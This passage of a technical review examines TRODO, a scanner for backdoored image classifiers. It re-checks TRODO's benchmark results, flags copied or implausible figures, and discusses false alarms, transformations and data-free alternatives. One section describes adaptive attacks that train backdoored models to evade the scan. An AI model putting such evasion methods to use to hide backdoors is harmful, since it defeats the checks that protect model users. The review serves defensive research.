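Mirzaei and colleagues built their own benchmark, so the models from the US research programme TrojAI are a useful check. The programme's engineers trained them without knowing about TRODO and made most later rounds harder. Like Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, the strongest competing method here, reconstructs triggers, but it spends most of its time on the classes that look most promising. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average time per model in seconds. The round descriptions come from the supplement to *DISTIL*.

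| Round | Main features | TRODO | Time | K-Arm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Artificial traffic signs in 5 classes | 86.2 | 152 | 91.3 | 262 |
| 1 | Patches of a single colour, one target class | 85.7 | 194 | 90.0 | 284 |
| 2 | Colour filters as triggers, up to 25 classes, 23 architectures | 78.1 | 107 | 76.0 | 1,743 |
| 3 | As round 2, with adversarial training | 77.2 | 122 | 79.0 | 1,634 |
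| 4 | Triggers for one source class, some working only under certain conditions | 82.8 | 118 | 82.0 | 1,581 |
| 11 | Up to 130 classes, and more inactive triggers, some in clean models | 61.3 | 984 | – | – |

On TrojAI, K-Arm is more accurate than TRODO in three of the five rounds for which Mirzaei and colleagues have results for both. Their claim that TRODO's large lead over earlier scanners extends to TrojAI therefore doesn't hold for accuracy. In rounds 2 to 4, the two scanners' accuracies differ by at most 2.1 points, which could easily be chance on test sets of 144 to 288 models.

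TRODO's clear advantage is speed. In rounds 2 to 4, it took about two minutes per model, while K-Arm took 13 to 16 times as long and Neural Cleanse took more than five and a half hours. In the two earlier rounds, TRODO was less than twice as fast as K-Arm.

Rounds 2 and 3 differ in design only in the adversarial training, and TRODO's accuracy changes by only 0.9 points between them. This supports the result from Mirzaei's own benchmark, using models that someone else trained. TRODO did better in round 4 than in rounds 2 and 3, even though round 4 has triggers that work on only one source class, which might have little influence on distorted images.

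In round 11, the scan mislabelled almost four in ten models. MM-BD, the only rival with a result for this round, scored 51.3%, hardly better than chance. Round 11 differs from round 4 in several ways, so the cause of the scan's errors is unclear. The number of classes may have contributed, because a threshold that suits a ten-class model may be wrong for one with 130. The inactive triggers may also have contributed. They were meant to make the real triggers more specific, and a network that has learned to tell the two apart may be less sensitive to small changes in the trigger's direction.

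Calibration could have contributed to the results in every round. Round 1 uses Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50, and round 2 uses 23 architectures. Mirzaei and colleagues publish settings for only three architectures, none of which appears in round 1, and they don't explain how they chose the settings for the models in these two rounds.

Mirzaei's group also had an advantage over the teams that took part in TrojAI. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme tested entries on sequestered models, which competitors couldn't examine. Mirzaei's group used rounds that the programme had already released, along with the answers. Nothing in this set-up would have prevented them from tuning TRODO on the test models, though that doesn't mean they did.

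### The 2025 re-test

*DISTIL*, the 2025 paper that introduced Mirzaei's next scanner, compares that scanner with TRODO and ten others. The backdoored models, which include ResNet, VGG, ViT and ConvNeXt networks, came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and models. BackdoorBench had only one clean model per architecture, so the researchers added 100 more.

In this comparison, TRODO's accuracy across eleven attacks averaged 81.0% on CIFAR-10, 78.6% on traffic signs and 76.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Seven of the attacks also appear in the original benchmark, so the results for those seven can be compared directly.

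| Attack | CIFAR-10, first test | CIFAR-10, re-test | Traffic signs, first test | Traffic signs, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| Blended | 97.0 | 85.0 | 75.8 | 84.3 |
| BPP | 96.0 | 83.9 | 98.2 | 89.1 |
| Input-aware | 92.3 | 71.7 | 99.2 | 64.5 |
| SIG | 78.8 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 67.5 |
| SSBA | 80.5 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| WaNet | 100.0 | 80.0 | 99.8 | 71.9 |
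| Average | 91.2 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 76.7 |

Accuracy on the seven old attacks fell by 9 and 14 points, so the four new attacks can't explain the lower averages. On traffic signs, the Input-aware attack went from one of the easiest to detect to the hardest. Warping backdoors also became much harder to detect.

The mix of architectures probably accounts for part of the drop. TRODO's original accuracy for vision transformers was 82.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the new average. On traffic signs it was 85.2%, well above the new 78.6%, so something else must also have changed. Calibration is a plausible cause, since VGG and ConvNeXt models need settings that the first paper doesn't give.

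MM-BD scored about the same on CIFAR-10 in both papers, 77.3% in the first and 76.4% in the second. TRODO's lead over MM-BD shrank from 13.7 points to 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 17.0 to 3.3 on traffic signs. TRODO seems to have been unusually well matched to the models in its own benchmark, since MM-BD should also have scored noticeably lower if the BackdoorBench models were simply harder to scan.

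BTI-DBF, a trigger-inversion method missing from the first comparison, beat TRODO's average on all three datasets in the re-test. On TrojAI, TRODO is ahead of BTI-DBF in all six rounds. However, *DISTIL* reports TrojAI results for TRODO that are identical to those in the first paper, so they were evidently copied and don't count as a second measurement. Some of the rivals' results did change. K-Arm went from 79.0% to 82.0% in round 3 and from 82.0% to 79.3% in round 4. It also has a result for round 11, 61.7%, which is slightly above TRODO's 61.3%.

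In the re-test, five of the eleven accuracies on traffic signs for THTP, another inversion method, match those on CIFAR-10 to the first decimal place. That many matches are very unlikely in separate experiments, so the table probably contains copying errors. TRODO's results don't repeat in this way.

*DISTIL* also tests scanners on TrojAI's object detectors, which are networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. TRODO was 52.0% accurate, about the same as guessing. The other older scanners scored between 37.0% and 54.3%, and the new scanner scored 63.7%. Mirzaei and colleagues had already written that TRODO would need adjustments for object detectors, so this test was outside its intended use.

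According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, TRODO can miss a backdoor if its OOD samples are unrepresentative or its method of perturbing them is weak. Mirzaei knows TRODO well but is not a neutral critic, because a new scanner looks better when older ones score lower. However, as TRODO's developer, Mirzaei is less likely than an outside group to have struggled to run it as intended.

Outside groups have so far tested other scanners. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used more than 5,000 backdoored models in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. Both papers review earlier detectors that need no data, including FreeEagle and MM-BD but not TRODO. Either collection of models would be large and varied enough for an independent test of TRODO.

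### Rival results that are hard to believe

TRODO's lead is reliable only if the results for the scanners it beat are, and some of those results are very strange. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1% in the all-to-all test. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it should have scored 47.5% even if it missed every backdoor, which is more than twice as high.

Four other scanners fall below this floor in the same test: MNTD (23.8%), ABS (30.4%), PT-RED (31.8%) and TABOR (45.6%). The ABS result is the hardest to explain, because Mirzaei and colleagues write that they adjusted its threshold to keep its false-positive rate at 5% across the tests. For Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, 5% was a target that depends on statistical assumptions, and the true rate could have been much higher.

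The lowest accuracy is 9.8%, for PT-RED on adversarially trained PubFig models. Reversing PT-RED's answers would give an accuracy of 90.2%, higher than TRODO's 80.9% on the same models. Clean models might sometimes look more suspicious than all-to-all backdoored ones, since a method that searches for one unusual class could find one by chance in a clean model. Some of the reported accuracies may also actually be the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

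With standard training, none of the strongest rivals scores below the 47.5% floor, so TRODO's 11.4-point lead doesn't depend directly on scores below it. But the description of thresholds covers only Neural Cleanse, PT-RED, UMD, ABS and K-Arm. It omits MM-BD and FreeEagle, the best rivals in the all-to-one tests, and a badly chosen threshold could lower either one's score by many points.

Other numbers in the paper also conflict:

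- K-Arm's all-to-all results are the same for ResNet-18 and PreAct ResNet-18 in all ten columns. In the all-to-one test, nine of its ten results for PreAct ResNet-18 and the vision transformer are identical, and the tenth differs by 0.1. At least some of these can't be real measurements.
- TRODO's main result for traffic signs is 96.6%, which means about 11 errors in 320 models. The results for the eight attacks average 90.8%, or about 29 errors. For the other datasets, the two calculations agree to within two points. With 90.8%, TRODO's overall average would be 89.6% instead of 90.7%.
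- Over ten runs, the reported variation of TRODO's average is 1.4, but the variations for the five datasets average only 0.66. An average can't vary more than its components do on average.

The last two errors are too small to affect the ranking. The repeated K-Arm results are more serious because they suggest that nobody carefully checked the results for competing methods.

### How comparisons of defences go wrong

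Problems like these are common in research on backdoor defences. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers from leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset. About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most papers didn't discuss what happens when the model is clean.

By these standards, TRODO's evaluation is better than most. It covers convolutional networks and a transformer, includes an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images unchanged, reports running times on TrojAI and repeats its main tests ten times. Mirzaei and colleagues also released their code. But they didn't test any models trained on ImageNet-1K, and most of their images are small.

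Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with published defences at their default settings. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, where only one stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. Most of these defences clean the training data or repair the model instead of scanning it, so their failures don't predict how well TRODO would do. A smaller, more relevant experiment tested three scanners, including Neural Cleanse. On average, the scanners worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other architectures, and TRODO also has its best results on ResNet-18.

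Unequal tuning is a subtler problem. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defence or tuning each with equal effort. They concede that default settings probably made some defences in their own study look worse than they are. Mirzaei and colleagues calibrated TRODO for each architecture and tried seven values of its main setting on the benchmark models, but ran the rival defences from public code. That code was mostly written for networks with standard training, so part of TRODO's large lead on adversarially trained models could come from the rivals' unadapted settings.

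It is unwise to compare accuracies from different papers, because the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the method. In the benchmark of Yu, Fang and colleagues, every earlier detector that needs no data caught fewer than 64.08% of the backdoored models, and every one that needs data caught fewer than 45.33%.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a scanner makes. On a balanced set, 90.7% accuracy means that the false-positive rate and the share of missed backdoors add up to 18.6%. The errors could all be missed backdoors or all be false alarms, and that many false alarms would be a serious problem in a repository where few models have a backdoor. The perfect scores for some attacks suggest that the false-positive rate was below 18.6%, at least on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and PubFig. But even if 20 clean models produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be 10%.

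### Attackers who know about the scan

An attacker who has read about TRODO can train a backdoored model to pass it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and only about 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues examined consider one. Mirzaei and colleagues tested two. In the first, the attacker trains the model to be less confident about familiar images and more confident about unfamiliar ones, so that the ID-score no longer separates them. In the second, the attacker tries to weaken the signature itself by making the ID-score of an OOD image change less when the image is perturbed.

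The table shows TRODO's average accuracy over the five datasets in per cent.

| Attacker's aim | All-to-one, standard | All-to-one, adversarial | All-to-all, standard | All-to-all, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to evade | 90.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| Similar confidence everywhere | 85.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Smaller signature | 87.1 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 74.1 |

The second attack has little effect with an all-to-one mapping but lowers the all-to-all accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9%. Mirzaei and colleagues don't explain the difference. The worst result is 67.0%, for adversarially trained PubFig models.

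The 11.6-point drop in accuracy understates the attacker's success, because accuracy also counts the clean models, which the attacker hasn't changed. If the scan wrongly flags 5% of clean models in both tests, it misses 20% of ordinary all-to-all backdoors and 43% of those designed to evade it.

Mirzaei and colleagues attribute TRODO's resilience to its random transformations, but they don't test this. Testing it would require running the same attacks against a scan with random transformations and one with fixed transformations, and they report results only for the random version.

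The explanation is also open to doubt, because networks can learn to handle whole families of random changes, which is why data augmentation works. Randomness only stops a network from memorising one particular distortion. An attacker who knows the three transformations might train the network on many random versions of them, without knowing which angles and patches the defender will draw. The second attack's success in the all-to-all test shows that random transformations are at best a partial defence.

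The two tests also don't show the worst an attacker could do. A determined attacker would try many versions, scan each one privately and release the one that passes most easily. The published formula for the second attack rewards the opposite of its stated aim. This is probably a misprint, since accuracy fell, but it leaves some doubt about which attack was run. Neither test covers simply rescaling a model's logits, which can lower the signature without changing any classification.

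However, an evasive model's low confidence on familiar images might make a buyer suspicious, and the extra training needed to evade the scan could weaken the backdoor or lower accuracy on clean images. Mirzaei and colleagues don't report the evasive models' clean accuracy or how often their triggers worked. If the triggers worked less often, the attacks were less successful than the drop in TRODO's accuracy suggests.

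### False alarms on unusually trained models

TRODO can wrongly flag a clean model because its developer trained it in an unusual way. It sets its threshold using one clean surrogate model, and the benchmark's models mostly follow BackdoorBench's standard settings. The main exception is adversarial training, which TRODO handles well. Mirzaei and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate, data augmentation or other common training choices among the clean models.

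*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that wrongly flagged two of six clean models in one test. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The detector's published false-positive rate did not reflect this risk because it was measured only on models trained with a single recipe. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

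That detector examines changes in weights, whereas TRODO measures how strongly a network's output responds to changes in the input. But the learning rate can also affect this response, as can any training method that changes a model's confidence. TRODO's only correction for such differences is the choice of surrogate.

A scan can also flag clean models by mistake. The detector in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) flagged 25% of the clean models in its test. Its next step, removing the suspected backdoor, lowered the accuracy of these models by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that their detector caught 99.03% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones. TRODO's results would be easier to judge if its detection and false-positive rates were reported separately like this.

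Some false alarms point to a real fault. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit a natural backdoor, such as a learned link between cows and grass, as easily as a planted one. An alarm about a natural backdoor would help a buyer judge the model's reliability, but it could also lead them to wrongly suspect the vendor of planting it.

A surrogate trained the same way as the suspect model would help, but the defender has to ask the developer for the learning rate and augmentation. Asking works when an honest developer has used an unusual training recipe. An attacker can lie, and would gain by describing a recipe that gives clean models large signatures, which would raise the threshold.

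## How does the choice of transformations and source images change the result?

Mirzaei and colleagues tested how the source and number of images affect TRODO's accuracy, but not how the transformations affect it. All their scans use elastic distortion, rotation and CutPaste together, and they never add, remove or replace a transformation or vary its strength. Nobody appears to have published such a test since. The best available evidence on choosing transformations comes from novelty detection, which is a different task.

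### Four sources of images

In one experiment, Mirzaei and colleagues replaced Tiny ImageNet with three other datasets: Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They also used the FID to measure how far each source is from the scanned models' training data:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For each of the two datasets, μ is the average of the image features from a pretrained network, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two datasets with the same averages and covariances have an FID of 0.

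The table shows the scan's accuracy in per cent, with the FID in brackets. The last column gives the Spearman rank correlation between FID and accuracy, calculated from these figures. A value of −1 means accuracy always falls as FID rises.

| Scanned models | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6 (67) | 92.3 (118) | 70.9 (134) | 91.2 (108) | −0.8 |
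| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 (145) | 82.6 (92) | 96.8 (76) | 91.0 (72) | −0.8 |
| Traffic signs | 80.4 (156) | 84.3 (105) | 95.2 (86) | 96.6 (84) | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5 (138) | 74.3 (124) | 82.0 (91) | 86.7 (79) | −1.0 |
| PubFig | 72.1 (120) | 73.2 (137) | 85.4 (89) | 88.1 (96) | −0.6 |

The choice of source images affects accuracy. Replacing Fashion-MNIST with STL-10 lowers accuracy by almost 24 percentage points for MNIST models but raises it by 18 for CIFAR-10 models. Sources closer to the model's training data tend to work better, as Mirzaei and colleagues expected, but the closest source is the best one in only three of the five cases. Tiny ImageNet is slightly closer than STL-10 to CIFAR-10, yet STL-10 gives accuracy 5.8 points higher. For PubFig, STL-10 is the closer source, but Tiny ImageNet works better.

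The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. With only four sources, a perfect ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring randomly. The five rows also aren't independent, because the four sets of colour images are all closest to the two collections of everyday photographs. The experiment therefore mostly shows that everyday photographs work well for models trained on colour images, while clothing and house numbers work well for models trained on digits.

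FID is even less useful for predicting how accurate a scan will be. SVHN has a distance of 118 from MNIST and gives 92.3% accuracy, while Fashion-MNIST has nearly the same distance from PubFig, 120, and gives 72.1%. Mirzaei and colleagues also measured the distance using the undistorted source datasets, whereas the suspect model is given distorted versions of the images.

The best result in the table, 96.8%, comes from scanning CIFAR-10 models with STL-10 images. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so most undistorted STL-10 images would be in-distribution or close to it. This fits the argument for near-OOD images, but it also means the scan depends heavily on the transformations to remove the classes, whereas photographs used to scan a digit classifier hardly need distorting.

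A defender without training images can't calculate the FID, but can still choose a source that looks similar to the training data. For all five sets of models, the most accurate of the three alternatives to Tiny ImageNet is also the one closest to the training data, and anyone who knew the classes could probably have guessed which one that was.

### Which images did the scans use?

The original caption implies that every scan in this experiment worked like TRODO-Zero, but the Tiny ImageNet column repeats TRODO's results.

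It is very unlikely that every scan used distorted training images and only the calibration changed, because the published settings hardly differ between datasets. For ResNet-18, the budget and threshold from STL-10 both lie between those from Tiny ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST. If only the calibration changed, accuracy should therefore be similar with all three. But for MNIST models it is 70.9% with STL-10, compared with 91.2% with Tiny ImageNet and 94.6% with Fashion-MNIST. A change of about 1% in the settings would have to cause about 65 extra errors in 320 models, and a slightly larger change would have to remove them.

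More likely, the caption is right and the Tiny ImageNet column contains the wrong results. Putting TRODO-Zero's results there leaves the rank correlations between −0.6 and −0.8, but the closest source is the best in only two of the five cases. STL-10 also becomes 6.5 to 14.1 points better than Tiny ImageNet for the four sets of colour images, although their distances are similar. STL-10's average over all five datasets would be 86.1%, against 79.4% for Tiny ImageNet.

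If this is correct, Tiny ImageNet is a poor default. A defender who used Fashion-MNIST for digits and STL-10 for everything else would reach 90.8% without any training images, practically the same as TRODO reaches with them. But it would be strange for Mirzaei and colleagues to choose Tiny ImageNet if they had seen such a difference. Their code may show which images they used, and repeating the Tiny ImageNet scans would settle the question.

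### The cost of having no training images

The table compares the accuracy of TRODO and TRODO-Zero in the main tests, in per cent, averaged over the five datasets. TRODO's figure comes first.

| Architecture | All-to-one, standard | All-to-one, adversarial | All-to-all, standard | All-to-all, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.7 / 79.4 | 87.3 / 77.0 | 87.5 / 79.2 | 86.1 / 78.8 |
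| PreAct ResNet-18 | 88.5 / 80.6 | 86.2 / 78.6 | 86.9 / 80.6 | 84.9 / 77.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8 / 73.7 | 82.0 / 71.0 | 81.9 / 75.6 | 80.0 / 72.4 |

TRODO-Zero is less accurate in every comparison, by 6.3 to 11.3 points. In the all-to-one test on standard ResNet-18 models, the share of wrong answers more than doubles, from 9.3% to 20.6%, although Mirzaei and colleagues call the loss of accuracy "only a minor drop". In the all-to-all test, TRODO-Zero still does better than the best rival, UMD, which scored 76.1%.

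Tiny ImageNet's distance from the training data may explain part of the gap. In the same all-to-one test, TRODO-Zero loses 8.3 points on CIFAR-10, 11.2 on CIFAR-100, 11.8 on traffic signs and 14.9 on PubFig. Across these four datasets, the loss grows with distance from Tiny ImageNet. MNIST is an exception because it is the furthest from Tiny ImageNet, but the loss there is only 10.3 points.

Calibration could be another cause. The surrogate appears to be a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, so calibration uses distorted versions of the surrogate's own training images. A TRODO scan likewise uses distorted versions of the suspect model's training images, but a TRODO-Zero scan uses distorted images from a dataset the suspect model was not trained on. If the ID-score of those images rises less, the threshold from the surrogate will be too high and the scan will miss backdoors.

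The defender could easily correct this before scanning a traffic-sign model by training a clean surrogate on another collection of signs and calibrating it with distorted Tiny ImageNet photographs. The published accuracies can't show how much this would help, but a comparison of AUCs could, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If TRODO and TRODO-Zero had similar AUCs, the problem would be the calibration rather than the images.

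### How many images are enough?

The number of images seems to matter less than their source. Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO-Zero on all-to-one models with 1% of the source images, which is the default (1,000 images, or possibly only 100), and with smaller shares. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Share of source images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
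| 0.1% | 77.3 | 75.0 |
| 0.2% | 78.1 | 75.7 |
| 0.3% | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| 0.5% | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| 1% | 79.5 | 77.1 |

Using ten times as many images improves accuracy by only about two points, and most of the gain comes before 0.5%. A small gain is expected because the signature is an average. If the rise in ID-score has a standard deviation of 0.2 from image to image, the standard error of the signature is 0.02 with 100 images and 0.006 with 1,000. That difference can only change the result for models very close to the threshold. More images therefore can't fix most of the errors, which must come from overlap between the true signatures of clean and backdoored models or from a badly placed threshold.

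However, the detailed results are suspiciously regular. Across the five datasets and two kinds of training, the steps from 0.1% to 0.2% and from 0.2% to 0.3% give 20 increases. Nineteen are exactly 0.7 points, and the other is 0.8. According to the same paper, TRODO-Zero's accuracy varies by 0.4 to 2.1 points between runs, depending on the dataset, so separate measurements should not agree this closely. Mirzaei and colleagues don't explain the pattern. It is plausible on statistical grounds that a few hundred images are enough, but this table adds little support for that conclusion.

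### What novelty detection suggests about transformations

Researchers in novelty detection have compared transformations directly and found that the best choice depends on the data. In experiments by Tack and colleagues, rotation was the most useful distortion for CIFAR-10, while noise was better for textures.

The benefit of adding another transformation also depends on the dataset. Tack and colleagues list results for an older type of detector, which learns to recognise how an image has been transformed. When it learned to recognise shifts as well as rotations, its average AUC rose from 0.884 to 0.898 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.777 to 0.798 on CIFAR-100. The gain was much larger on ImageNet-30, a set of larger photographs in 30 classes, where the AUC rose from 0.653 to 0.779, so an experiment on CIFAR-10 alone would have made adding shifts look almost unnecessary.

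More transformations are not always better. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a detector that chooses its own set of transformations and gives each a weight. Using every transformation with equal weight lowered the AUC by 2.76 percentage points compared with optimising both the set and the weights. Optimising only the set or only the weights gave results in between. The choice of set mattered more, possibly because it was optimised over a full training run, while the weights were optimised over only the next few updates.

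TRODO applies the same three transformations to every image, whatever the suspect model classifies. Five of its developers also worked on a method that adapts to the data. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, point out that a rotated picture of a bottle may still look normal, while a rotated car may not. Their method, AutoAugOOD, gives each transformation a weight in four steps:

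1. It applies the transformation to all the training images.
2. A pretrained network extracts features from the original and transformed images.
3. A technique called t-SNE reduces each image's features to a single number, which gives one distribution for the originals and another for the transformed images.
4. It measures how far apart the distributions are and converts the distances for all transformations into weights with softmax.

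The distance is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, in both directions. If three transformations had distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. For each batch of images, AutoAugOOD then draws a random number of transformations, with higher-weighted ones more likely to be drawn, and applies them one after another.

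Compared with earlier detectors, the complete detector improved the average AUC over a range of datasets by 7% and halved the variance. Those detectors differ from it in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

The same paper gives a theoretical argument for using examples close to the training data. Suppose normal images follow a bell curve centred on 0 and real outliers follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer doesn't have real outliers and trains on substitutes, so the detector learns a boundary halfway between the normal images and the substitutes. An adversary can move any image by 0.5 towards the wrong side of the boundary.

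| Centre of the substitutes | Boundary | Normal images rejected | Real outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

Training on substitute out-of-distribution samples that are too far from the in-distribution data puts the learned boundary between the two in the wrong place. This argument doesn't apply to TRODO, because its scan doesn't train a model, so there is no learned boundary.

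AutoAugOOD also gives the most weight to the largest distance, although small distances are better according to the theory. The two are compatible only if the developer has already excluded transformations that distort images too strongly. Otherwise, a scan that uses AutoAugOOD could end up with far-OOD images.

All these methods choose transformations that help a detector recognise unfamiliar images. A scanner instead needs transformations to which clean and backdoored models respond differently, and a transformation that works very well for one purpose could be useless for the other. The results give good reason to doubt that one fixed set suits every model, but they don't show which set a scanner should use.

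### Distortions that are too weak or too strong

We can predict some effects of the transformations from how the scan works, although nobody has tested these predictions. If a distortion is too weak, many images stay in-distribution and start with a high ID-score. Recalibrating the budget doesn't solve this.

Suppose the defender calibrates so that a clean model's ID-score reaches 0.5, and the same perturbation raises the log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), by 1.5 times as much in a backdoored model. The gap between the two models then depends on the starting score:

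| Starting score in both models | Clean model after | Backdoored model after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

With a higher starting score, a smaller budget is enough to reach 0.5, and the backdoored model has less opportunity to stand out.

Even a minority of recognisable images can change the outcome. Suppose a backdoored model's ID-score rises by 0.75 for properly distorted images but only from 0.95 to 0.99 for images that are still recognisable. If a share p of the images is recognisable, the signature is

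S = 0.75 · (1 − p) + 0.04 · p

The published threshold for ResNet-18 corresponds to a mean rise of 0.68. The signature falls below this threshold once p exceeds about 10%, and the model passes. A larger signature could stay above the threshold with more recognisable images.

A stronger distortion should give a lower starting score, but it may also shrink the difference in sensitivity between the backdoored model and a clean one, because blind spots are easier to reach from near-OOD images, according to Mirzaei and colleagues. If they are right, the best strength is a compromise between these two effects. The strongest distortion seems best in the table only because the table treats the backdoored model as 1.5 times as sensitive for every kind of image. The best strength probably also depends on the dataset, since a distortion that makes a face unrecognisable may leave a traffic sign easy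 to read.

### Transformations that resemble the trigger

Elastic distortion and warping triggers such as WaNet both bend the image. If a backdoored model responds to many kinds of bending, elastic distortion could partly activate the backdoor before the perturbation begins. The starting score would then be high, which would make the backdoor harder to detect with TRODO, but a defender who also compares starting scores would easily notice it.

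The opposite is plausible, because an attacker who uses WaNet normally also trains the network on randomly warped images with correct labels, so that only one particular warp activates the backdoor. The network then learns to recognise objects despite random bending, so images with gentle elastic distortion may stay in-distribution. Their starting score would again be high, but for the correct class instead of the attacker's target.

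TRODO's accuracy on WaNet, which ranges from 82.2% to 100% across the five datasets, can't settle this, because every scan included elastic distortion.

CutPaste could interact with patch triggers in a similar way. It adds a small rectangle with sharp edges, and a network trained to react to a white square in the corner might also react slightly to a bright rectangle there. Any such effect would probably be strongest when CutPaste is the last transformation applied and the rectangle stays sharp and upright.

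Rotation and elastic distortion also blend neighbouring pixels, which creates intermediate colours, whereas a quantisation trigger reduces the number of colours. Blending might therefore make a quantisation backdoor harder to activate, but any such effect must be small, because BPP, the quantisation attack, was the easiest of the eight to detect. None of the three transformations deliberately changes an image's overall colours, so a colour-shift trigger is the least likely to be affected, except where CutPaste recolours its patch.

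Training augmentation causes a different kind of interaction because it also affects clean models. If a developer trained a clean model with random rotations, a surrogate trained without them would give the wrong budget and threshold. Leaving rotation out of the scan might work better for such a model, provided the other two transformations are strong enough.

### An experiment to separate the effects

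Anyone with the benchmark models could test these predictions without training many new networks. The simplest set to use is the 1,600 standard ResNet-18 models with all-to-one backdoors or none, 320 for each dataset. Three comparisons would cover the main questions:

| Question | Conditions to compare |
|---|---|
| Which transformations matter? | All eight combinations of the three, including no transformation |
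| How strong should they be? | Each transformation alone at three strengths |
| Does the order matter? | All six fixed orders of the full set |

The first two comparisons both include each transformation alone at its normal strength, so there are 20 different conditions and 32,000 scans. At two minutes per scan, roughly what TRODO needed for many of the TrojAI models, the scans would take about 44 days on one graphics processor or less than a week on eight.

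The condition without transformations is especially important because, if undistorted photographs from another dataset worked just as well, the transformations would be unnecessary whenever that dataset and the model have no classes in common. The researchers would need to run this condition with images from the other dataset as well as training images, since undistorted training images are in-distribution and should give a very small signature.

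The contribution of a transformation is the average change in AUC when the researchers add it to the four combinations that lack it. For rotation, R, this is

effect of R = (1/4) · Σ [AUC(A with R) − AUC(A)]

where A stands for no transformation, elastic distortion alone, CutPaste alone, and both together. If rotation improves the AUC greatly on its own but hardly at all when CutPaste is already present, the two do much the same job and the scanner may need only one.

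Every condition should use the same source images and, wherever possible, the same random angles, shifts and patches. Otherwise, chance differences between images could look like effects of the transformations. Comparing conditions on the same models also makes the experiment more sensitive. If each condition used a different set of 320 models and accuracy were near 90%, chance alone could produce a difference of four percentage points.

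The budget needs recalibrating for each condition, because a weaker distortion gives a higher starting score. The threshold needs recalibrating too if the researchers report accuracy as well as AUC. They could follow the example of DFBScanner, a detector that examines the weights of a network's last layer and doesn't use images. Yu and colleagues set its threshold separately for each architecture and dataset, using both clean and backdoored models. For TRODO, the models used to set the threshold should be different from those used to test it.

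The researchers should also record the starting scores and report results separately for each attack. If elastic distortion partly activates warping backdoors, removing it should lower the starting scores of WaNet models more than those of BadNet models. If the scores are high only because gentle distortion leaves the images recognisable, a clean model trained on random warps should have the same high starting scores as a WaNet model.

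A few extra clean models would be worth training, half with random rotations and half without. If the two halves have similar signatures when the scan uses all three transformations, developers' use of rotation is not a serious problem for TRODO. If only the models trained with rotations cause false alarms or have unusually high starting scores, the defender needs to know how a model was trained before choosing the transformations.

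## Do scans that start from noise or generated images do as well?

TRODO starts from distorted photographs, but a scanner can also start from random noise, generated pictures or no picture at all. Only *DISTIL* tests such a scanner on the same models as TRODO, and that newer scanner was about ten percentage points more accurate than TRODO. Some of the other scanners below find most backdoors without any natural images, but they need hundreds of reference models.

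### Starting from random images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, built an early data-free scanner, which needs only the network's weights. Like Neural Cleanse, it relies on the assumption that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, but it looks for this shortcut from any starting point. It takes a random image, which can be pure noise, and alters it to maximise the response of neurons in the layer before the final classification. This is a form of feature inversion, which works backwards from a network's internal features to an image that produces them. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, searches that started from three ordinary photographs and from an image of noise all recovered the trigger, a small cross.

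A second version needs one clean image per class. It computes one change that makes the classifier mislabel many images, and a separate change for each image that pushes it towards a suspected target class. If that class is the real target, both kinds of change should use the same shortcut and produce similar internal features. Both versions had an average AUC of 0.99 in the original tests, which covered three architectures and included attacks that leave the labels of poisoned images unchanged.

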